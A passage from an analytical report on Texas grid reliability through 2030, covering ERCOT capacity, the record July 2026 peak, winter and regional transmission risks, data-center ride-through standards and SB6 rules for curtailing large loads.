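To reach 6% growth at 9 p.m., Texas would need 9.7 GW more effective capacity by 2030 than its signed projects provide. At current ratings, that means about 10 GW of new gas turbines or 26 GW of batteries. Webb reports that ERCOT warned legislators of reliability risks unless the mix of generation changes. Very little new gas capacity is on its way. The Sierra Club lists 310 MW with signed agreements and opening dates by October 2027, which is less than the capacity of a single large plant. All the grids in NERC's assessment added only about 7 GW of gas in the year to summer 2026, Utility Dive reported.

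Equipment is one obstacle, because only a few manufacturers make the large turbines that utilities and lenders trust. Ascend Analytics, the consultancy with the 120 GW demand forecast, told Utility Dive that turbine shortages had contributed to withdrawals from the Texas Energy Fund. Without a delivery date for its turbine, a developer can't tell a lender when the plant will start earning money. High-voltage equipment, permits and experienced construction firms are also in short supply.

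The Texas Energy Fund offers cheap state loans to developers of dispatchable plants. The loans are meant to make gas plants easier to finance, but they don't move developers up the queue for turbines. In late 2025 ERCOT's planners still counted 8.8 GW of projects from the fund, with simple gas turbines due from 2027 to 2030, according to ERCOT's *2026 LTSA Update Current Trends Capacity Expansion Results* (2025). That is almost twice the gas capacity with signed agreements in the Sierra Club's list. By June 2026, ERCOT had approved two of the fund's units, with a combined 408 MW, to connect for testing.

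Costs have also risen, though official estimates may not show by how much. ERCOT has commissioned a new study of what a gas plant has to earn to cover its costs, and Hanson and colleagues report that it will assume the turbine market returns to normal. That is reasonable for a plant opening well into the 2030s. But if a developer has to order a plant now, the study could make market prices look high enough to cover the plant's costs when they aren't.

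### Does the energy-only market pay enough?

Ascend argues that the energy-only market no longer gives lenders enough certainty to finance the plants Texas needs. Its evidence comes mostly from battery projects. Those that sold power at market prices earned less than their owners had forecast, and lenders increasingly want contracts that guarantee revenue. Forward prices, at which companies trade power for future delivery, have also repeatedly differed from actual prices, so they are a poor basis for a loan. Gas plants would face the same problem because their profits could depend on a few hot evenings with little wind, or on other plants breaking down.

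Brent Nelson, who leads market intelligence at Ascend, told Utility Dive that either scarcity prices will stay too low for developers to build, or they will rise enough to attract new plants and customers won't be able to afford them. Attracting new plants this way is expensive because existing generators receive the higher price too. If the price rose by $1,000 per MWh for 20 hours while demand was 90 GW, the extra cost would be $1.8 billion, but 5 GW of new gas plants would receive only $100 million of it. Contracts signed in advance would protect many customers at first, but their next contracts would cost more.

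That dilemma is less damaging than it sounds, because capacity markets also pay existing plants. The difference is that their payments are steadier, which makes borrowing easier. Ascend's own demand forecast also implies a third possibility, which Nelson overlooks. If data centers can't get power, they won't open, and prices will rise less.

The best argument for the energy-only market is that Texas added more than 16 GW in 2025 without paying anyone to promise capacity. Prices have been low since then, as they should be in a market after a building boom. In July 2026, the month of the demand record, ERCOT's day-ahead purchases of reserves cost $9.85 million (ERCOT), or about 19 cents for each MWh customers used. McDonald, the independent market monitor, would read such a price as a sign of plentiful supply. Lenders who lost money on batteries may have financed too many, and their losses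 aren't a reason for customers to guarantee their returns.

But the boom mostly added supply in the early evening, and the shortage is moving later. In principle, prices will rise in those later hours too, making batteries that discharge for longer and plants that can run all night more profitable. Battery owners can respond within a year or two. Ascend's argument is most convincing for gas plants, because developers have to order turbines years ahead, before prices rise. Energy-Storage.news reports that Ascend expects solar and storage to make up 75% of new capacity through 2030. John Moura of NERC welcomed the record additions of 2026 but said that early fall and winter still required more firm and dispatchable plants, according to the American Public Power Association.

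Texas has begun to change the market without abandoning it. In July the PUCT approved the Dispatchable Reliability Reserve Service, which the legislature had ordered in 2023. ERCOT will pay plants to stand by in case net load is higher than forecast, especially after sunset. Five members of ERCOT's technical committee, from independent generators and cooperatives, voted against the service. ERCOT reports that several of them wanted it to support a broader reliability standard as well as cover day-to-day forecast errors. ERCOT was still working out how batteries could take part. The new payments should help owners of existing gas plants, but lenders to new ones will probably want revenue they can predict years ahead.

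A larger reform could follow from the state's new reliability standard, which limits how often outages may occur, how long they may last and how much power customers may lose. ERCOT must test the grid against the standard at least every three years, starting with simulations of 2026 and 2029. If the grid doesn't meet the standard, ERCOT must give the PUCT a list of possible market changes and recommend one, and the independent monitor will review them. Both this assessment and the next CDR have been delayed because they need a new demand forecast.

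## How to test the warning against the summer of 2026

ERCOT expected record demand in the summer of 2026 but little risk of a shortage. In June it forecast a peak of about 92.2 GW. Woodfin told ERCOT's board that temperatures would probably be near normal, but that the grid was ready for a summer as hot as 2023, the second hottest on record.

In its monthly outlooks, ERCOT put the chance of an emergency on the peak day at about 0.2% for July and 6% for August, both below the 10% at which it calls the risk elevated.

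The July estimate relied on a demand forecast that was far too low. ERCOT's central forecast for 9 p.m., the riskiest hour, was 74.6 GW. On July 22 it expected more than 84 GW at that hour, according to Inside Climate News' *Texas' Grid Operator Prepares for More Demand Than Ever This Week* (2026). ERCOT's simulation includes hotter days than average, but the July estimate of 0.2% still probably understated the risk. The August estimate is a better guide because it used a newer demand forecast.

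### July 22, hour by hour

Demand passed the previous day's record just after noon, according to *Another Record Bites the Dust* (2026), an analysis by Grid Status, a company that tracks power markets. Demand averaged 91.1 GW between 5 and 6 p.m. EIA, the federal energy statistics agency, reported that gas supplied 48% of the power at the peak and solar 32%. Batteries were charging more than they were discharging because power was plentiful. Power cost less than $30 per MWh at ERCOT's main trading hub, according to S&P Global's *Triple-digit high temperatures boost Texas power grid to new peakload records* (2026).

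The evening was harder because solar output was falling and there was very little wind. This pushed net load to a record 75.7 GW at around 8 p.m., above the previous record of 68.4 GW from a cold morning in February 2025. IEEFA's *Despite record summer demand, solar, storage kept ERCOT prices low* (2026) reports that batteries were supplying 11.4 GW by then, more than any source except gas. At 9 p.m. they still met 11.9% of demand. Prices rose only as the batteries ran down, and the real-time price peaked at $378 per MWh at around 10 p.m.

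Subtracting battery output from the 8 p.m. net load leaves about 64 GW for all other sources, nearly all of it from gas, coal and nuclear plants. In its July outlook, ERCOT expected roughly the same amount from those plants after normal breakdowns and maintenance. More of them may have been working that day than ERCOT assumed, but Texas was still using most of its conventional capacity and would have been very short of reserves without batteries.

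### Why there are two peak figures

News reports often give the record as 91.3 GW. That number comes from ERCOT's real-time data and seems to be a momentary reading from around 5 p.m., while the 91.1 GW figure is an hourly average. ERCOT later recalculates demand from more accurate data, and its figures become official only after several months, Inside Climate News reported.

ERCOT's later recalculation of peak demand can erase a record. On August 20, 2024, its public tracker showed 85,931 MW, which *ERCOT breaks all-time demand record Tuesday* (Terry, 2024) reported as a new high. ERCOT (2025) later put that day's peak at 85,245 MW, slightly below the 2023 record of 85,508 MW. For July 22, 2026, ERCOT (2026) gives a preliminary hourly peak of 91,134 MW, while other reports based on its data give 91,089 MW, a difference too small to matter here.

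Battery charging makes a larger difference. ERCOT has left it out of its public demand figures since December 2025, and in late July it sometimes exceeded 2 GW at the daily peak. With charging included, July 30 would have had higher demand than July 22, according to Grid Status. Leaving it out makes sense for judging whether the grid is short of power, because battery owners can stop charging when supply gets tight.

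### Comparison with 2023 and 2024

The table compares July 22 with the days of highest demand in 2023 and 2024. The 2024 solar and battery figures are estimates based on the increases that Grid Status reports.

| | August 10, 2023 | August 20, 2024 | July 22, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak hourly demand | 85.5 GW | 85.2 GW | 91.1 GW |
| Solar output | Nearly 10 GW at the peak | About 21 GW at its highest | 28.7 GW at the peak, 33.6 GW at its highest |
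| Highest battery output | No more than about 5 GW, the total installed | About 4 GW | 12.0 GW |
| Real-time prices per MWh | Nearly $2,400 in the peak hour | Up to $5,000 | Below $30 in the peak hour, up to $378 later |

Spare capacity at the peak also grew. ERCOT's tracker showed about 12 GW more capacity than demand at the 2024 peak, and The Texas Tribune reported more than 20 GW at the 2026 peak.

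Starting in mid-August 2023, ERCOT made eight appeals to Texans to save power within a few weeks, according to Taylor Press. The emergency on September 6 came on a day without record demand. RTO Insider's *ERCOT Walks 'Balancing Act' During Recent EEA* lists unusual heat, low wind and the evening drop in solar output among the causes. ERCOT made no appeals in summer 2025, according to Canary Media's *Solar and batteries had a record-setting, grid-stabilizing summer in Texas*. It also made none on the two record days in July 2026. It issued only two operating notices that month, one about a geomagnetic storm and the other about a planning calculation that didn't finish on time.

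Prices stayed low all summer. From June through September 2023, day-ahead prices rose above $125 per MWh on 75 days and above $1,000 on 20. In the same months of 2026, they passed $125 on five days and never exceeded $229. IEEFA, a research institute that favors renewable energy, credits solar and batteries. Campbell Faulkner, a commodity broker quoted by S&P Global, also credits ERCOT's planning of maintenance outages and its new method of buying energy and reserves together. Gas was also cheap, at about $2.50 per million British thermal units against a five-year average of $3.63 for the date. Cheap gas lowers ordinary power prices, but it can't explain the absence of prices in the thousands, which come from a shortage of reserves.

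### A longer test in August

The July heat wave broke after two days of records, but August stayed hot. Demand averaged 74.5 GW in the week ending August 22 and 73.7 GW the week after, compared with a pre-2026 record of 70.0 GW, according to *Weekly average load in ERCOT continues near record high* (Mey, 2026). Daily peaks averaged 87.8 GW over the month, and all but five were higher than the 2023 record. Dallas had its third-warmest August in records going back to 1899, according to ERCOT's *Monthly Temperature & Precipitation Review* (2026).

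*Texas Grid Predicts Record Demand as Heat Rises, Wind Power Sags* (Rosenthal and Hast, 2026) reported that ERCOT expected demand to break the July record on each day from August 20 to 24, just as wind output was due to fall by as much as 5 GW. But the July 22 record still stood when the summer ended.

### What caused the higher demand

The 2026 peak was 7.4 GW above the 2025 peak. As summer approached, the consultancy Energy Aspects estimated in *PJM sets the tone for tighter summer* that weather-adjusted demand had grown by about 3.3 GW. If that is right, the remaining 4.1 GW would come mostly from heat, though it also includes any change in how much large customers cut back at the peak.

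Woodfin's outlook makes it possible to divide the 3.3 GW further, but only roughly.

| Cause of the increase since 2025 | Estimate, GW |
|---|---|
| Hotter weather and changes in voluntary cuts | 4.1 |
| New crypto mines | 0.5 |
| Data centers and other new large customers | 1.7 |
| Population, other businesses, oil and gas, and smaller data centers | 1.1 |

The estimate for data centers and other large customers is probably too high. It is what ERCOT expected them to add between May and September, so some of it would have arrived after July 22. For the large sites that ERCOT had approved, the sum of each site's highest draw in the month rose from 4.1 GW in October 2025 (ERCOT, 2025) to 4.4 GW in July 2026, while their approved capacity grew much faster, from 7.5 GW to 9.5 GW. The figure for crypto mines may also be too high, because many mines switch off when demand peaks.

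Data centers affect demand more in some parts of Texas than in others. Grid Status found that, at any given temperature, demand in ERCOT's West zone had risen sharply since the Stargate campus in Abilene began operating, and demand in South Central Texas had risen by several gigawatts. Michael Pickens, an analyst at S&P Global, sees the fastest growth in western Texas and attributes it to data centers and the oil and gas industry, but he doesn't say how much each added.

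Comparing demand on hot days removes some of the effect of the weather. The average temperature where Texans live was 91.5°F on July 22, 2026, and 93.8°F on July 19, 2022, when demand was no higher than that summer's peak of 80.0 GW. Demand was therefore at least 11 GW higher on the 2026 day, even though it was cooler, which implies growth of at least 3.3% a year. From the 2023 peak to the 2026 peak, demand grew 2.1% a year, and the weekly record grew at about the same rate. Goldman's 9% would be a sharp acceleration from either rate.

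### Was the grid already short in 2026?

The Texas grid was not short of power in the summer of 2026. On July 22, demand set a record while there was very little wind, and ERCOT still had plenty of spare capacity. The lack of an emergency that summer is weaker evidence, because most summers pass without one even when the risk is high. ERCOT estimated a 16% chance of an emergency on the peak day of August 2024, according to Click2Houston's *Could Texas face rolling blackouts in August?* (2024), and none occurred.

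Goldman's warning was about the years to 2030, so one good summer can't refute it. On July 22, ERCOT forecast nearly 98 GW of capacity for 9 p.m., about 17% more than its demand forecast of 84 GW. That margin is consistent with very different outcomes in 2030. If demand at that hour grows by 9% a year and capacity by 6%, the margin will shrink to about 4% by then, but if both grow by 6%, it will still be 17%.

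Pickens said that new supply had outpaced demand growth this summer, whereas Goldman expects demand to grow faster than supply on average through 2030. He is right about the afternoon, when solar helps most. In the evening, record net load meant that gas plants and batteries had to supply more power than before, and Energy Aspects considered the market "nominally tighter year on year" before counting new supply. The Texas Tribune reported that Vegas, ERCOT's chief executive, expects peaks like July's to become harder to meet within two to three years.

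### Early signs of tightening

The evening margin is the most direct measure to watch. The 14 GW of spare capacity forecast for 9 p.m. on July 22 is a useful baseline for later summers, although some of it may have been batteries with little charge left. The table lists other measures with their latest 2026 values.

| Measure | Latest value | Earlier value |
|---|---|---|
| Record net load | 75.7 GW (July 2026) | 68.4 GW (February 2025) |
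| Highest hourly chance of an emergency on August's peak day | 6% (2026) | 16% (2024) |
| Days from June through September with day-ahead prices above $125 per MWh | 5 (2026) | 75 (2023) |
| Forward prices for 2026 to 2030 | $53 to $55 per MWh (May 2026) | Higher (May 2025) |
| Plant running hours ordered by ERCOT | 422 (July 2026) | Slightly more (June 2026) |

Only the net load clearly points to a tighter grid. *Summer Markets Outlook* (Collins, 2026) reports forward prices that suggest traders in May expected few shortages before 2030. But these contracts cover 6 a.m. to 10 p.m. on weekdays, so they miss the late evening, when much of the risk now falls. Their prices also average a few very expensive hours with thousands of ordinary ones, so twenty hours at $5,000 would add only about $24 to the average price for a year.

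Low forward prices also discourage developers from building new plants. Collins compares these prices with the $138 per MWh that a new gas peaking plant needs to earn. The comparison exaggerates the problem, because such a plant sells mostly when prices are well above average.

Reserve prices respond sooner. ERCOT found that they fell between April and July, which suggests that supply was comfortable. On July 22, one type of reserve reached $325 per MWh as batteries ran down. It had cost $683 on March 23, when demand rose in the evening while many plants were closed for spring maintenance. The grid may therefore tighten first on a warm spring evening, even if the next summer peak passes easily.

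ERCOT's orders to plants are harder to interpret. It can order a plant to run if it expects too few to be available, and in July 89% of the hours it ordered were for extra capacity rather than to relieve congested lines. A steady increase in these orders could mean that the market was no longer bringing enough plants online or that ERCOT had become more cautious, so they are best read alongside evening prices and reserves.

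## What a summer-peak comparison leaves out

Goldman's growth rates describe the summer peak for the whole ERCOT grid. Texas could have enough power plants for every summer evening and still run short on a winter morning, or in one region that power lines can't fully supply. Even with spare power, it could have an outage if demand suddenly fell by thousands of megawatts.

### Why a freeze is harder than a heat wave

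On a summer evening, the grid is strained for a few hours, until homes cool down. In a freeze, heating keeps demand high all night, and it often peaks around breakfast. Solar farms produce almost nothing for about 14 of those hours. ERCOT (2025) lists winter mornings before solar output picks up among its periods of highest stress, and Texas RE's *NERC and ERCOT Reliability Reports* (2026) gives 7 to 8 a.m. as the riskiest hour in all three winter months.

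Peak demand in winter is close to peak demand in summer. According to Texas RE, demand reached 80.4 GW on February 20, 2025, about 5 GW below the summer record at the time. The February peak was 2.5 GW above ERCOT's estimate for typical winter weather, and the reserve margin was about 9.9%.

Cold weather also reduces supply. Ice stops wind turbines, and pipes and instruments freeze at power plants. Gas wells produce less just as homes burn more. Some of the equipment that moves and processes gas needs electricity, so a power outage can cut off fuel to the plants needed to restore power. All of this happened in February 2021, when millions of Texans lost power for days. The Dallas Express' *Is Texas AI Boom Creating the Next Big Power Grid Crisis* puts the storm's death toll at 246.

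Texas has since required power plants to prepare for cold weather, and Winter Storm Fern tested those preparations in January 2026. About 10 GW of gas and coal capacity was out of service during the storm, in line with ERCOT's expectations, according to The Cannon Online's *Forecasting the Future of the ERCOT Grid, Part 1*.

Fern was a milder test of total supply. Demand peaked at 75.6 GW on January 26. ERCOT (2026) estimates that it would have reached 84.6 GW that morning without various reductions in use, but had no figures for the effect of closed schools and businesses. Before that winter, NERC had warned that Texas could be 14.9 GW short if demand hit 85.3 GW in extreme cold, The Dallas Express reported. ERCOT's estimate is within 1 GW of that level, but the grid had to serve 9 GW less than the estimate.

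Reserve costs also suggest that winter is the harder season for the grid. ERCOT spent $41 million on day-ahead reserves in January, about four times as much as in July, the month of the demand record (ERCOT, 2026).

Data centers' steady demand adds to this problem. New solar farms supply no power before dawn, and solar and batteries make up almost four-fifths of the capacity that has signed agreements and is due to open by 2030. The winter margin could therefore shrink even if effective summer capacity kept up with demand.

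### How long batteries can cover a shortfall

If a shortfall is no larger than a battery fleet's power, the time the fleet can cover depends on its stored energy:

**Hours covered = stored energy ÷ shortfall**

The table shows how a fully charged battery fleet with 20 GW of power and 48 GWh of energy would perform in a shortfall lasting from 6 p.m. to 8 a.m. Texas had close to 20 GW of battery power in July 2026. The 48 GWh figure assumes the fleet can run at full output for 2.4 hours, which is ERCOT's estimate of the average for proposed batteries, based on projects with signed connection agreements.

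| Shortfall | Time covered | Hours left uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| 3.4 GW | 14 hours | 0 |
| 5 GW | 9.6 hours | 4.4 |
| 10 GW | 4.8 hours | 9.2 |
| 20 GW | 2.4 hours | 11.6 |

The same fleet could cover a 12 GW shortfall for four hours on a summer evening. The 20 GW row matches the largest outages ERCOT ordered in February 2021. Batteries would have delayed outages of that size until about 8:25 p.m.

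Supplying 10 GW through a 14-hour night would take 140 GWh of storage, or about 58 GW of batteries that last roughly 2.4 hours at full output. Gas plants with secure fuel, or batteries that last much longer, would do more for winter reliability per gigawatt than these short-duration batteries.

How much power the batteries can supply on the second night depends on how much they recharge. If they lose 15% of the energy they take in, refilling the fleet requires about 56 GWh, or 7 GW of spare power for eight hours. That is plausible on a clear day, since solar output reached 29.7 GW in January 2026. Recharging is much harder under cloud and ice, when heating demand may use all the available power. The Cannon Online modeled demand in a storm expected once in ten years and found prolonged overnight outages, because the batteries ran down after sunset and couldn't recharge until morning.

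### The outlook for winter 2026–27

NERC's November 18 assessment was fairly reassuring about Texas. *New Data Centers Will Add Pressure to US Power Grid This Winter* (Skinner, 2026) reported that NERC classified no region as high risk, and it did not list Texas among the places at elevated risk. *Fuel constraints could challenge grid this winter, despite resource improvements* (Walton, 2026) reported that the main concerns were in parts of the Midwest, the Southeast and New England. A year earlier, NERC had placed ERCOT among the regions at elevated risk.

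ERCOT's own outlook is less reassuring. Its December briefing put the risk of an emergency above last winter's because demand had grown faster, according to Whitney Huddleston, a meteorologist at the weather company Meteomatics, cited in *How El Niño Could Affect ERCOT This Winter* (Trapnell, 2026). The two outlooks don't necessarily conflict, because last winter's risk was low enough that it could rise and still be small. ERCOT called the risk low for January, and its highest hourly estimate for March was 1.64%.

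Forecasters expect a strong El Niño, a warming of the Pacific that tends to make Texas winters cooler and wetter. Christian Nagel of Rayburn Electric Cooperative told Trapnell that a strong El Niño may make Arctic air less likely to reach the state. But a disrupted polar vortex caused the 2021 freeze, and Amanda Robinson, a meteorologist at Climavision, said another could still happen during El Niño. Last winter was the warmest on record in Texas and still included Winter Storm Fern, so a mild seasonal forecast is a poor guide to the worst three days. Robinson also warned of ice on power lines, which can cut power to neighborhoods even when the state has enough generation.

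### When one region runs short

A statewide reserve margin is calculated as if power could reach every customer. In practice, too much current overheats a power line, making it sag or fail. When a line disconnects, its power shifts to neighboring lines, which may also overload. ERCOT therefore limits how much power flows into a region so that losing one line doesn't set off a chain of failures.

Far West Texas has wind, solar, batteries and gas plants, but on a calm night it depends on power from the rest of the state. In February, ERCOT estimated that it could reliably serve up to about 9,500 MW of demand there under critical conditions. It expected a new 345-kilovolt line, due in June 2026, to raise that to about 10,500 MW.

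Suppose demand in the region reaches 11,000 MW on a calm night. ERCOT would have to cut off 500 MW of it, even if the rest of Texas had the 14 GW of spare capacity that ERCOT forecast for the evening of July 22. If ERCOT waited too long, overloaded lines could disconnect one after another and cause outages far beyond the region.

If the region's demand were already at the old limit and grew by 9% a year, it would use up the new line's extra 1,000 MW in about 14 months. ERCOT doesn't expect the next major increase in import capacity until the end of 2029.

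On windy days, West Texas instead produces more power than its lines can carry out. These export limits led to $127 million in congestion charges in the year to September 2025, according to ERCOT. ERCOT projected $147 million for 2030, the most for any constraint in its main scenario for that year. A statewide supply total can therefore overstate how much West Texas wind power reaches Dallas or Houston, and how much power from gas plants near Houston reaches the oil fields.

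The long-term answer is a network of 765 kV lines, the first new voltage class in Texas in more than 60 years. At the same current, one of these lines carries 2.2 times as much power as a 345 kV line and loses a smaller share of it as heat. According to *Power crunch puts West Texas at risk of rolling blackouts* (Webb, 2026), the full plan covers about 3,400 miles and costs $33 billion, which works out to nearly $10 million per mile.

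In April 2025, the PUCT approved three 765 kV paths into the Permian Basin, the oil region of West Texas, which ERCOT expects in service in 2031. ERCOT's board endorsed the rest of the network in December 2025. Another project, a 765 kV substation with a line of about 130 miles, would bring roughly 2,500 MW more into Central Texas, where growth has strained the existing lines.

In August 2026, with the paths approved but the lines' routes still undecided, the PUCT was preparing to vote on utilities' applications to build about 1,200 miles of lines. Ranchers objected to lines across their land and to a shortened approval process, and some said they had less than 30 days to prepare a legal challenge. State lawmakers asked the PUCT to wait until the legislature could change the law.

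Woody Rickerson, ERCOT's chief operating officer, told the PUCT that month that without more power lines, West Texas could have rolling blackouts, or "times when people couldn't have electricity", within five years. His warning doesn't depend on the inflated April forecast, because all of ERCOT's demand scenarios showed overloads on the current system at times. Whether the blackouts happen also depends on what ERCOT allows to connect, since it could hold back new data centers until the lines are ready.

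Some measures could help before then. ERCOT has suggested raising line limits on cool nights, when the air carries away more heat, and scheduling maintenance in daylight, when local solar farms are running. It has also considered requiring crypto mines to follow its dispatch instructions. Many mines already switch off when prices are high, but that won't be enough if most of the growth comes from customers that need power all night.

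### When demand disappears at once

A power grid can also become unstable when it has too much power. Lightning or a fallen branch can cause a short circuit, or fault, on a transmission line. Current rushes toward the fault and voltage drops across the surrounding area until automatic switches isolate the line, usually within about a tenth of a second. Most equipment stays connected through the dip, an ability engineers call ride-through.

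Computers are more sensitive to voltage dips, so when one occurs, a data center's backup system switches the site to batteries, then often to diesel generators. This keeps the owner's computers running, but one fault can make many data centers leave the grid at the same moment.

Power plants can't cut their output instantly, so the surplus energy makes their generators spin faster, and frequency rises above 60 hertz. Voltage rises too, because the lines carry less power and so lose less voltage. If either rises too far, power plants disconnect to avoid damage, which can leave the grid short of power within seconds.

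The initial rise in frequency depends on how much energy the grid's heavy rotating machines store:

**Rise in hertz per second = 60 × lost demand ÷ (2 × energy stored in rotating machines)**

If the grid's spinning machines store 150 gigawatt-seconds of energy, losing 3.2 GW of demand would make frequency rise at 0.64 hertz per second, and losing 6 GW would make it rise at 1.2. With half as much stored energy, both rates would double. Solar farms and batteries have no such machines, and modern wind turbines connect to the grid through electronics. The risk can therefore be greatest on a mild, windy night when few conventional plants are running, so a forecast of the summer peak can't be used to assess it.

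The official investigation of the April 28, 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal doesn't support a close parallel with Texas, though ZeroHedge's summary of Goldman's note compares the two. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European transmission operators, attributes the blackout to a combination of factors, including oscillations, gaps in voltage control, and generators that reduced output or disconnected. Voltage began to rise out of control at 12:32 p.m. and triggered a series of shutdowns, according to Bayern Innovativ's *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage*. Digital Substation reported that Spain lost all 25.6 GW of its national load in a cascade that lasted about 90 seconds.

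Spain's blackout is a limited but useful comparison because it shows that rising voltage can make power plants disconnect faster than operators can respond. Data centers disconnecting from the grid did not cause the blackout, and it isn't evidence that Texas will have too few power plants.

Northern Virginia offers a better precedent. On July 22, 2026, also the day of the Texas demand record, a fault on a 230 kV line made numerous data centers switch to backup power. Henry (2026) reports in *Large Load Risk* that the grid lost roughly 3,000 MW of demand and frequency spiked across the eastern United States. Control systems took longer than usual to restore normal conditions. The eastern grid is several times larger than ERCOT's, so the same loss would disturb the Texas grid much more.

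Texas has had smaller events. ERCOT counted 28 since the start of 2023 in which large computing sites dropped at least 100 MW, Utility Dive reported. ERCOT had earlier reviewed 24 events and found that all involved crypto mines (ERCOT, 2025). In four of those, the fault had disconnected the sites' supply line, so better equipment at the mines wouldn't have helped.

### What ERCOT's tests found

ERCOT considers 3,200 MW the most demand the grid can lose at once without risking unstable frequency. Its September 2025 studies used 2,600 MW, according to GridMonitor's *09/19/2025 ERCOT LLWG Meeting Summary* (2025).

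In May 2026, ERCOT published *Final Ad Hoc Interim Voltage Ride-Through Assessment for Large Loads* (Cheng, 2026), a study of about 20 GW of large loads, including eight planned sites. Engineers simulated severe faults at 147 points on a model of the 2028 grid and identified four groups of sites that could each drop far more load than the limit allows.

| Group | Approved capacity, MW | Could disconnect, MW | Share of approved capacity in use at which losses reach 3,200 MW |
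|---|---|---|---|
| North and North Central 1 | 6,684 | 5,957 | 54% |
| North and North Central 2 | 6,510 | 5,791 | 55% |
| West Texas 1 | 5,760 | 5,438 | 59% |
| West Texas 2 | 6,141 | 5,914 | 54% |

The last column assumes that every site in a group uses the same share of its approved capacity. The groups' combined capacity is about 25 GW, more than the simulation included, so some sites must belong to more than one group. Adding the four losses would therefore overstate the risk.

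The simulation assumed that every site was drawing its full approved power. None of the groups was actually using as much as 3,200 MW, according to ERCOT's *Results of Final Ad Hoc Interim VRT Assessment for Large Loads* (2026), a late-June notice. But the margin may be small. The large sites that ERCOT has approved since 2022 used about 46% of their approved capacity in July, measured at each site's highest draw that month. If the four groups are similar, they could reach the limit when existing campuses fill up, even if Texas approves no new ones.

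*Interim LL VRT Assessment Update* (Cheng and Huang, 2026) reports that ERCOT is tracking the groups' power use and preparing plans with the utilities. If a group approaches the limit, ERCOT may restrict how much power its sites draw. Capping the loss from each group at 3,200 MW would leave 41% to 46% of its approved capacity unused, so the cap would also slow the demand growth behind Goldman's warning.

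*PGRR 122 Reliability Performance Criteria for Loss of Load* (Huang, 2026) found that transmission upgrades would be ineffective for most of the faults ERCOT tested. Paying generators and batteries to reduce output very quickly wouldn't work either. ERCOT has proposed making 3,200 MW the formal planning limit for loss of load. If a study showed a larger loss, ERCOT and the utilities would look for a transmission fix costing less than $200 million. If they found none, ERCOT could give new sites less capacity or curtail them in real time.

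A separate rule already covers sites that lose power because the fault disconnects their own line. For projects that submitted their studies from June 2025 onward, it limits the loss from any single such failure to 1,000 MW. Those losses also count toward the total, so if a fault would disconnect an 800 MW site directly, other sites can drop only 2,400 MW before the grid reaches the limit.

### The ride-through standard

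On July 9, 2026, the PUCT approved ERCOT's first ride-through standard for large computing sites, effective August 1. ERCOT's *PUCT Report* (2026) sets out how long a site must stay connected at each voltage.

| Voltage, as a share of normal | Minimum time connected |
|---|---|
| Above 120% | None |
| 110% to 120% | 1 second |
| 90% to 110% | No time limit |
| 80% to 90% | 2 seconds |
| 50% to 80% | 0.5 seconds |
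| 35% to 50% | 0.25 seconds |
| Below 35% | 0.15 seconds |

The times at low voltage are short because a normal fault ends quickly. A site may reduce its draw during a deep dip, but it must return to at least 90% of its earlier level within two seconds of voltage recovering. Staying connected isn't enough, since a site could do that while running on its batteries. The site must also keep running indefinitely at frequencies between 58.8 and 61.2 hertz.

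A site that fails faces no immediate fine. Its owner has 90 days to find the cause, another 90 days to write a plan and 180 days to carry it out, so a fault in one summer might not lead to a repair until the next. ERCOT can order the site off the grid sooner if it poses an imminent risk. ERCOT is developing stricter requirements for the computer models that developers submit, which should make future tests more accurate.

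The standard's main weakness is its exemption for older projects. It doesn't apply to sites that were running or had ERCOT's approval to start by November 14, 2025, or to many that had signed and funded their connections by then. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, first asked for a cutoff of January 1, 2027, which would have exempted many more. None of the sites in the four groups meets the standard, and Huang notes that it exempts most existing and near-term sites. The standard should keep new campuses from adding to the problem, but ERCOT will have to manage the existing risk by limiting power use or persuading owners to upgrade.

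ERCOT's *New Ride-through Requirements for Large Computational Facilities* (2026) describes the thresholds as achievable with modern power systems, but the Texas Blockchain Council, which represents crypto miners, estimates that dedicated batteries would cost more than $1.6 million per MW, or $800 million for a 500 MW site. That could ruin a crypto mine, but an AI campus costs far more per megawatt to build and may already have batteries that its owner can reprogram.

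Industrial customers also argue that ERCOT has no legal power to regulate companies that only buy electricity. PUCT staff replied that the commission's approval gives ERCOT that authority. E&E News' *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online* reported that opponents might sue. A successful lawsuit would leave ERCOT more dependent on curtailing sites while regulators elsewhere are considering its approach. According to Henry, a draft NERC paper recommends the Texas standard as the starting point for national rules. Federal regulators have told NERC to file a plan for further standards by March 31, 2027.

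## Who cuts back, who brings power and who pays

Goldman's calculation adds new data centers to peak demand as if they would use as much power in the tightest hours as at any other time and take it all from the grid. Some could instead cut back for a few hours or bring their own power plants, and SB6 sets rules for both. The PUCT is also changing how large customers pay for power lines, which affects their incentive to cut back.

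### Whose power ERCOT can cut

SB6 created four ways to reduce large customers' demand when power is short. The table combines ERCOT's progress report on new laws, *89th Legislative Session* (2026), with a summary by the law firm Butler Snow, *Texas Legislature Adopts New Law Regarding Large Load Interconnection and Operation*.

| Rule | Who it covers | When ERCOT can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Load shed | Non-critical customers that connect to transmission lines after 2025 | During controlled outages |
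| Backup generation | New or expanded sites above 75 MW with backup generators | In an emergency, after it has used nearly all the reserves it buys |
| Co-location | Data centers beside power plants that joined the grid before September 2025 | Before or during an emergency |
| Demand management service | Customers of 75 MW or more that volunteer in return for payment | When it expects an emergency |

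The backup rule applies to generators that can serve at least half of a site's demand but can't export power, according to COMPASS (2025), a University of Texas policy summary. The customer can either run them or use less power.

The load-shed and backup rules mostly change who loses power. Suppose Texas is 8 GW short on a freezing morning. If ERCOT can cut 8 GW of data centers, no neighborhood has to lose power, but by then ERCOT has used up its other reserves and prices are extreme. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* also requires ERCOT to count a backup deployment as firm load shed when it adjusts prices. Prices therefore still reflect the shortage, but customers still pay scarcity prices.

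The voluntary service works earlier. ERCOT would give customers 24 hours' notice, according to slides from the Public Utility Commission of Texas (2025). SB6 bars customers from the service if they already cut back when wholesale prices rise or take part in another reliability program. This stops ERCOT from paying for cuts it would get anyway, but it excludes the customers with the most practice at cutting back.

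In July 2026 the PUCT was still working on the rules for the service, and ERCOT hadn't started several steps that depend on them. ERCOT also has to contact data centers through their utilities. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that Thomas Gleeson, the PUCT's chairman, wants the legislature to let regulators contact data centers directly in an emergency.

### What a data center can do

A data center can shift its computing, run on batteries or start its generators. An operator can pause an AI model's training, save the progress and resume hours later. It can't delay a chatbot's answers for hours, but it can send some requests to data centers in other states.

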